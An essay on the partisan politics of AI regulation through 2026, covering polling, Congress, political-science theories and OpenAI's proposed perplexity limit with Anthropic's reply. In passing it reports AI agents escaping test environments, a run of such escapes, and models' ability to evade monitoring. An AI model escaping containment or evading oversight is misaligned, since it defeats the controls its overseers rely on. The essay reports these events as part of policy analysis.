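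The survey was done only once, so evidence that Congress has changed has to come from other sources. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt". But recommendations are easier to agree on than binding rules. In the 2021 survey of state legislators by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to want formal regulation. Some of the divide in Congress may therefore have existed before members had to take positions on particular bills.

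### Voters swapped places

The best-known evidence of agreement among voters is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Both figures include independents who leaned towards that party.

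This equality was probably not a settled consensus. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*. Republicans then became less worried and Democrats more worried, and the 2025 survey was taken as their levels of concern crossed. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited. But McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that figure by age, not by party, so it does not show whether the parties have continued in opposite directions.

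Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party is in power. The respondents are drawn from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country, and each month's figures come from only about 330 people across all parties.

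Answers to Pew Research Center's questions about confidence fit this explanation. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, as reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
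| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Under President Biden, Republicans were more doubtful about government than Democrats by 16 points, but under President Trump, Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points. Measuring only the size of the gap would show a slight fall in polarisation, even though the parties had switched sides.

People's answers about government regulation may reflect their views of the president more than their views of AI. That explanation works less well for opinions of companies, which show a similar change. In the annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the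 past year.

Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only one point, despite its dispute with the Trump administration. This may be because few Americans have used its chatbot, Claude. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 6% of adults had, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. But Anthropic was well known enough to be included in a list of highly visible brands, where it ranked 15th for reputation. Voters evidently don't see all AI companies as being on the same political side.

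The Pew finding of equal concern is compatible with the Axios Harris gap. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which people may judge by what they see at work or school, while Harris asked about companies, some of which had openly associated themselves with Trump. The polls were also nearly a year apart.

### Majorities in both parties want regulation

By autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on almost every question. The figures below come from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of likely Georgia voters, an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

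| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

Most Democratic and Republican voters take the same position on regulation, but Democrats are more united. Most Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

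The gap between Democrats and Republicans is widest on inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. It is smaller on extinction, the question closest to the dispute over frontier models, partly because fewer people in either party see a high risk of extinction, which leaves less room for a gap. The ratio of the share of Democrats who worried to the share of Republicans who did was almost as high for extinction as for inequality.

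Most of these gaps fall between the gaps Gallup found on climate change, which were 11 points in 2001 and 41 in 2010. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked whether warming had begun, while these polls mostly asked for judgements about AI. But it suggests that opinion on AI is already more partisan than opinion on climate change was in 2001.

Voters have not settled on which party handles AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better.

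### Using AI is different from approving of it

Democrats are more critical of AI than Republicans, but they also use it more at work. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed answers from 17,369 American workers in a Gallup panel in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. Bloom and Makridis counted independents with the party they had most recently named and left out those who had never named one.

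They then tested whether party explained the difference. Across the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to be frequent AI users. Controlling for education, age and other personal characteristics reduced the gap to 0.8 points, small enough to be chance. When the researchers also compared people in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to be frequent users.

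A hypothetical example shows how education can produce a party gap in AI use. In the panel, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. If 35% of graduates and 15% of other workers used AI often, whatever their party, frequent users would make up 26.4% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. The gap would exceed five points even though party had no effect on how often anyone used AI.

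The controls explain the gap, but Democratic workers still encounter AI more often, and over time that could affect what they want from the government. However, how much people use AI is weak evidence of what they think of it. An employer may have installed the software, and people can find a tool useful and still want rules for it. One Georgia Republican told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she jokingly called ChatGPT her boyfriend, but she wanted both the government and the companies to be accountable for AI.

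Democrats use AI more than Republicans but are also more worried about it, even though the heaviest users in the Annenberg surveys were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Something else must therefore outweigh any reassurance Democrats get from using it. For the same reason, a map of places where many jobs involve AI does not show where people support it. Brookings gives a similar warning about its own estimates of AI exposure by county.

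The party gap in opinion could also partly reflect other differences between Democrats and Republicans, such as age. Young adults are especially wary of AI, and they lean towards the Democrats. Researchers could test this by comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age and education, as Bloom and Makridis did for AI use.

Early evidence suggests that Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs are dividing for reasons other than their jobs. In 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. In a revised version of the paper, Bloom and Makridis report that the gap had reached 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026. Differences in education and occupation could not explain this gap, although they could explain the gap in use. A single quarter is weak evidence, but the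 next few rounds of the panel should show whether the gap lasts.

### How far each component has moved

These polls cannot provide a score on Hutter and Grande's index because they do not measure AI's share of all political argument. To calculate one, researchers would need to code coverage of several election campaigns, including the issues that compete with AI. The index's separate components still give a reasonable picture of how politicised AI is.

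AI has become more salient to politicians. By June 2026 nearly half of Congress had said or done enough about AI for NOTUS to classify them, and that autumn candidates and their supporters spent heavily on advertisements about data centres. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 95% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, so public awareness has little room to grow. But hardly any voters in the midterms named AI as their most important issue. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since.

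Actor expansion is clearest outside Congress. The House task force had 24 members, whereas the disputes of 2026 drew in governors, super PACs and residents who collected signatures against data centres. Pew's surveys also show a larger potential audience for these disputes, with about half of American adults now using chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between. Using a chatbot does not make someone a participant, so these figures are weaker evidence that more people are taking part.

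Politicians have polarised the most, at least in the sense that members of Congress now mostly divide by party, though it is less certain how far apart they are. Voters have polarised less. They differ by party on trust, companies and the size of the risks, but majorities in both parties want more regulation.

By December 2026, Congress had still not split along party lines over rules for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and the Senate voted almost unanimously in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws. A member's general attitude to AI therefore does not reliably predict their vote on a particular safety bill.

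## What moves an issue into party competition and what takes it out

Some disputes over AI have entered party politics, by several routes, and some of those have since left it. Others never reached it. The table compares eleven cases as of December 2026, including the two older issues.

| Case | Starting arena | Where it went | Who moved it | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws, 2019–2022 | Regulatory | Mostly stayed there | Individual legislators | Worries about particular tools | Mostly laws with votes from both parties |
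| California's frontier bills | Regulatory | Technical, then back | Governor Newsom | His veto of SB 1047 | A milder disclosure law |
| Federal override of state laws | Regulatory | Partly party-political | Republican leaders and the White House | The spread of state laws | No statute |
| US testing institute | Technical | Stayed there under new names | Trump administration | Change of president | Testing continued |
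| Pentagon and Anthropic | Regulatory | Party-political for a time, then the courts | Hegseth and Trump, then Anthropic | Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits | Conflicting rulings |
| New York's RAISE Act | Regulatory | A party primary | AI donors on both sides | Bores's run for Congress | A weakened law; Bores lost |
| Data centres | Regulatory | Party-political | Residents, then candidates | Power bills, land and secrecy | Candidates in both parties turned critical |
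| Frontier AI in Britain | Party-political | Regulatory | Labour ministers | Labour's move into government | No bill |
| EU AI Act | Regulatory | Technical, then back | EU institutions and member states | Late technical standards | Law passed, parts postponed |
| Embryo research in Britain | Technical | Regulatory, through free votes | Successive governments | The arrival of IVF | Settled by law since 1990 |
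| Climate change in the US | Technical | Party-political | Politicians and industry | Proposals to tax or cap emissions | Lasting party divide |

Among the cases here, only climate change ended in a lasting contest between the main parties. Data centres became an election issue, but candidates mostly competed to oppose them. Political scientists have several explanations for why parties take up some disputes and not others. Eleven cases from different countries and decades cannot prove any of these explanations, but some of them predict things that did not happen.

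### Signals from party leaders

The best-known account of how an issue comes to divide two parties is *Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, which is about race in American politics. In the 1950s, Republicans and Democrats in Congress differed little on civil rights. The 1958 election added liberal northern Democrats to Congress, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Party activists took sides after the politicians did, and ordinary voters followed once they could see the difference between the parties.

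On this account, politicians should divide along party lines before voters do. AI has followed this pattern so far, since the gap between the parties is wider among members of Congress with a public record on AI than among the public. Data centres are an exception. President Trump defended them, but many Republican candidates ignored him and most Republican voters opposed having one nearby.

The political scientist Kyle Saunders has argued since the 1990s that voters play a larger part than Carmines and Stimson allow, and applies the argument to AI in *AIPolitics 18*. Saunders argues that once party leaders make their positions clear, voters move to the party that matches what they already believed rather than adopting a new position. If Carmines and Stimson are right, party leaders can decide what AI comes to mean, but if Saunders is right, voters' existing views on regulation and business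 will limit that choice.

The 2021 survey of state legislators favours Saunders's account, because Democrats already wanted formal rules more than Republicans did when neither party had a settled position on AI. Shifts in voters' opinions after the 2024 election favour Carmines and Stimson's, because Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats more worried as the presidency changed hands. Both processes can happen at once, and only surveys that reinterview the same people can show how many changed their minds and how many changed party.

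Experiments show that party cues can strongly influence people's opinions. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they followed their party whatever the plan contained, and most denied that the label had influenced them. But when John Bullock gave people more detail about a health policy in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did.

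These experiments concern welfare and health, and AI could differ because most people know less about it. Toscano and Stone's 2026 survey combined a candidate's party with a position on AI, but it asked whether people would vote for the candidate, so it cannot show whether the party label changed what they thought of AI. A direct test would describe the same frontier safety bill to everyone, but tell some people that Trump supports it, tell others that Democratic leaders support it, and name no supporters to the rest. Bullock's result suggests that the party label would matter less for data centres, which people can judge for themselves, than for a rule on outside audits.

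### Reputations and politicians with little to lose

Leaders must have a reason to send a signal. In *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), a study of European parties, Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt argue that new issues usually come from challenger parties, which have never held office. These parties look for a subject that established parties would rather not discuss because it divides them internally.

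John Petrocik's work on "issue ownership" in the 1990s adds that candidates emphasise problems that voters already trust their party to handle. Christoffer Green-Pedersen argues that large parties matter most, and that they take up an issue when it helps them against their main rival. In his comparison of euthanasia in three countries, secular parties in Belgium and the Netherlands could use the issue against strong Christian democratic parties. Euthanasia stayed outside party competition in Denmark, which had no such rival.

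Parties and candidates seem to take up an issue when they can gain by opposing a rival on it, an explanation that fits more of the cases than any other. No main British party could gain by opposing embryo research, because each had members on both sides. The leader of the Liberal Democrats, a smaller party, called for a pause in work on superintelligence while Labour ministers avoided introducing a bill. In the Ohio Senate race, Sherrod Brown attacked an opponent who had personally recruited data centres.

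American parties were slow to compete over frontier models. In September 2026, *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor 2026) reported that neither party had yet claimed the role of standing up to large technology companies, and that Democratic leaders were reluctant to do so. Neither party had a reputation on AI to defend, and Saunders shows that both had reason to hesitate, because each contains supporters and critics of AI and any leader who campaigns on it risks conflict within their own party. Among Democrats, Bernie Sanders and the unions oppose a business-friendly group that includes the investor Reid Hoffman. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon oppose Vice President JD Vance and the technology investors.

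Radical right parties are the main exception. In the 33 parliaments, they spoke about AI and work much as other right-wing parties did, although De Vries and Hobolt's theory would lead us to expect them to campaign on automation, which threatens many of their voters and which larger parties mostly welcome. Immigration may already be a more effective issue for them.

### Attention and technical difficulty

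The political scientist William Gormley argued that the politics of regulation depends on how much attention an issue gets and how technically complex it is. He named the four combinations after the places where people settle such issues. Each has its own participants, standards for a good decision and typical failures. The AI examples in the table are approximate, because a dispute can change type within weeks.

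| | Technically simple | Technically complex |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | **Hearing room:** votes on data centres | **Operating room:** the withdrawal of Fable 5 |
| Low attention | **Street level:** notices to job applicants in Illinois | **Board room:** bargaining over government review of new models |

If Gormley is right, politicians should turn to the simple parts of a complex subject as it gets more attention. The midterms fit this well. Candidates spent heavily on advertisements about buildings and power bills, but hardly any campaigned on how to audit a frontier model.

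A complex issue can still enter party politics. Climate science is at least as difficult as AI testing, yet American parties divided over it because politicians could argue about taxes without mastering the science. They could do the same with AI by arguing about federal power or the wealth of technology executives. Gormley's scheme also does not predict whether parties will take opposite sides. British embryo research was complex and, by 1990, prominent, but the parties there never competed over it.

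### Business power when few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by Pepper Culpepper, examines rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Voters rarely cared about these rules, so politicians had little to gain by mastering them and relied on company managers, who had the expertise and the lobbyists. The managers usually got what they wanted. When voters started to care, politicians had a reason to oppose the managers, and the managers' advantage shrank.

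The AI industry has broadly done better in private lobbying than in public disputes. Lobbying helped reduce the government's voluntary review of new models to 30 days, while the ban on state AI laws was defeated 99–1 after a public campaign against it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. It then spent little on contested races in the autumn, when more voters were paying attention.

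American climate policy shows a limit to the theory. Fossil fuel companies kept winning in Congress even as public attention to climate change rose, because one party had taken their side. Public attention hurts an industry most when both parties want to be seen opposing it. AI companies might therefore be safer with firm support from one party than with weak support from both, though they would then suffer whenever that party lost.

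Culpepper's managers also mostly agreed with one another, and AI companies do not. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million in election spending by the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million by groups that want more safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which backs stricter rules. When companies want different rules from one another, none of them can present its view to a busy politician as the industry's expert opinion.

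### Events that change what people think is at stake

An event can draw attention to an issue faster than a campaign can. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied how Congress responds to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

New models and incidents have changed the course of several AI disputes. ChatGPT's release led the European Parliament to add rules for general-purpose models, and Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking prompted the June 2026 order. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped from a test environment.

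A political proposal can also move an issue into party competition. According to *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, Politico dates the turning point in American AI politics to the attempt in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years. The attempt failed, but it united people who had little in common, even though nothing about the technology had changed that month. An interest group that asks for too much can therefore attract the attention it wanted to avoid.

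Events explain when politicians take up an issue better than they explain which position they take. In response to the same run of escapes and cyberattacks, some politicians called for a treaty, while Trump complained that fears were exaggerated. People who already have a side tend to interpret an accident as supporting it, so an event is more likely to produce agreement before the parties have divided.

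Of the five explanations, the incentives of parties and politicians best account for whether an issue enters party competition. Events and attention give politicians an opportunity to take up an issue, but embryo research had both and did not become a party issue. Signals from leaders then help spread a division that some politicians already have a reason to create.

### Ways out of party competition

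Delegation to experts lasted when politicians had first made the main moral choice. Parliament fixed the 14-day limit on embryo research and left the regulator to apply it, and the arrangement has survived several changes of government. The EU left harder choices to its standards bodies, and politicians took the subject up again when the standards were late. Governor Newsom's expert group took the dispute out of the California legislature for about a year. That was long enough to change the bill, but it did not settle how dangerous frontier models are.

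Free votes also lasted in Britain, where they kept embryo research out of elections for decades. They are much harder to use for AI, because a government can govern without a collective position on the moral status of an embryo but could hardly do so without one on a technology that affects its economy, its armed forces and its relations with the United States.

**Splits inside parties** keep leaders quiet until someone outside the leadership benefits from raising the issue. Britain's membership of the European Community divided Labour in the 1970s, so Prime Minister Harold Wilson held a referendum in 1975 and let ministers campaign on both sides. The question later divided the Conservatives. The UK Independence Party won over some of their voters on the issue, and David Cameron called the 2016 referendum that took Britain out of the European Union. The splits over AI that Saunders describes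 could also become an open contest if a presidential candidate in 2028 finds that the support of half a party is enough to win its nomination.

Whether a law takes an issue out of party competition depends on who voted for it. Britain's 1990 embryo act had supporters in every main party, so no later government gained by repealing it. Democrats passed the 2022 clean energy subsidies without Republican votes, and Republicans cut them back three years later. A frontier AI law that Democrats passed with the votes of four Republican senators would fall between these cases. It would probably last longer if companies had already built their safety systems around it, because repeal would then save them less.

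**Fading attention** is the least reliable way for an issue to leave party competition. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns how much solving it would require and gradually loses interest. The underlying conflict remains and can surface later, as when civilian nuclear power became one of America's most disputed technologies after two quiet decades. Downs also noted that agencies created while attention is high usually outlive it, which gives supporters of AI regulation a reason to prefer an institution to a one-off restriction.

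### A limit based on predicting text

The newest attempt to move the dispute back into the technical arena is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. It proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

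The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word. For each token that actually comes next, researchers take the probability *p* that the model had given it. They then average over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*

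perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit would be a floor that companies agreed not to go below.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures, which help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quoted a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but preferred it to computing power alone. A limit on computing power would miss much of the recent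 progress, which has come from using that power more efficiently.

That weakness already affects the law. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use that figure as the threshold for frontier models. If Anthropic's total includes all the training that the laws count, many of its new models fall below the threshold.

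### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

The first problem is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results on practice tasks such as coding. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures.

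| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

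Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), another Chinese report, explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Companies also calculate loss on their own data and in their own units, so their figures aren't directly comparable. An independent body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text, but the test would still miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

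A cap on pretraining alone might even make models less safe, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. This would be harder to game than a single number, but it would require more judgement, because somebody would have to decide what to do when a model scored badly on one measure and well on the others.

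### Whether a number can settle a dispute over values

The 14-day rule shows that a number can help people who disagree about morality to live under one law. It worked because an inspector could check it, researchers could not easily game it and Parliament had the authority to choose it. Perplexity is weaker on all three counts. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

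Better measurements could answer some of Kaplan's technical objections, but not the question of how capable AI should become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". OpenAI would limit even a system that followed its instructions perfectly, because people could still lose control of their future to it. That is a judgement about what role people should keep, which cannot be made by testing how well a model predicts text.

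People who reject the goal of building superintelligence would not accept any threshold. Sanders and the supporters of Alex Sobel's bill in Britain want to ban it, much as three members of the Warnock committee opposed all experiments on embryos. On the other side, people who think China is the main danger may reject any limit that does not also apply to Chinese companies. A numerical threshold could still be useful to people between these positions, who accept some limit but disagree about where to set it.

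If elected politicians first decide what the limits are meant to protect, experts can look for measures that serve that purpose and replace them when companies learn to game them. If companies choose the numerical limits before that, they make part of the political decision on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a legislative route. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has proposed five elements as a minimum for any effective law and opposes broad preemption of state rules.

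### Leicht's case against seeking attention

Anton Leicht thinks some safety advocates are making a mistake by wanting the public to help set these limits. Many of them assume that if more voters worry about AI, politicians will respond with better policy. *Seductive Salience* argues that a prominent issue gets tied to whatever voters are already angry about. When unemployment rises, people will blame AI whether or not it is responsible. A politician who has fought corporations for decades will treat AI as another corporate abuse, and the resulting policy will suit that older fight.

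This matters most for frontier safety, where Leicht thinks whether a rule works depends on its details. A crude rule might push companies to keep their strongest models inside the laboratory, where the public has less influence over them. His main example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he calls so incoherent that its likely supporters defended it only as a way to send a message. He accepts that attention helps block things, and that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, cannot pass without it.

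Leicht would prefer that industry and safety advocates compromise before voters take an interest. He recommends that both sides use their political money to keep precise questions out of campaigns, and that advocates prepare good proposals for the issues that will become prominent anyway. He acknowledges the democratic objection to delaying the public's say, but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

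Leicht warns in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that advocates who frame their proposals in one party's language may fail to persuade that party and still make the other suspicious of them. A proposed rule on testing could then become associated with one party and still not pass.

### The case for a public movement

The strongest argument against keeping an issue quiet starts from Culpepper's finding that business has more influence over policy when the public pays little attention. Leicht points out that safety advocates now have money and experts, but companies still control the models and most of the information about them. If advocates promise to keep an issue quiet, companies have less reason to offer them anything in return.

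Leicht partly accepts this, since he wants the threat of populism to push companies towards a deal. But companies will believe the threat only if someone organises voters. Advocates who follow his advice would depend on others to do the organising he advises against.

Organisers can also argue that AI would have drawn attention without them. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate recalls planning to avoid AI during the first months of a campaign, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. At a later town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, or over half counting data centres. Some people therefore connect AI with their own lives without prompting from a safety group, though those who attend town halls are unusually interested in politics, so their questions do not show what most voters care about.

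The democratic argument for consulting voters in advance is stronger for frontier AI than for most policies. Voters can judge a tax law after living under it and elect someone to repeal it. If superintelligence could put human control permanently at risk, consulting voters afterwards might be too late.

### What happened in 2026

Leicht was largely right about where attention would go. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, according to Politico figures cited by ynet. In the 2026 cycle, 659 did, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. Voters could share that feeling without wanting any particular rule for frontier models.

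Safety advocates' success also came to depend on matters they could not influence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, since more voters cited other issues. By Gage's count, all 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. Most of them, however, were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Advocates who gained allies from that electoral swing could lose them in the next one.

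The election somewhat weakened bipartisanship. Public First had supported candidates in both parties so that stricter rules would not be associated with only one. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. The next Congress will therefore have fewer Republicans who owe the group anything. *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) summarised the outcome as "the techlash is blue". It also quotes conservatives who blame their party's alliance with the industry, so Republicans may yet compete for the same voters.

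Other evidence fits less well with Leicht's expectation that attention would make AI politics volatile. Public demand for regulation stayed steady while opposition to data centres rose, and politicians changed more than voters did. Attention also did not prevent detailed legislation. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act during an election year, with tiers, audits, hearings and sponsors from both parties.

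Quiet politics was also tried in 2024, when few voters were following the subject. A House task force agreed on dozens of recommendations, but Congress still passed no general law on frontier models. California's quieter process after the SB 1047 veto did produce a law, which is the best evidence for Leicht's approach, but legislators secured it by removing the ban on dangerous releases. Leicht could fairly reply that companies should have compromised sooner, though organisers would say that companies had no reason to.

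The companies' recent offers support the organisers' view more than Leicht's. OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss common limits in detail after a year of escapes, cyberattacks and growing public hostility. The escapes may have mattered more than the hostility, since both companies could see that their controls had failed. Leicht's position is compatible with such an agreement. According to a summary of his interview in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he thinks a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might.

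Public pressure has so far been more effective at stopping proposals and frightening candidates than at determining the rules for frontier models. Private bargaining has produced more precise rules, but they have required little of the companies. Safety advocates probably need both, and timing is the main difficulty. A detailed bill has the best chance of passing if its drafters finish it before public attention peaks and it still has sponsors in both parties at that point.
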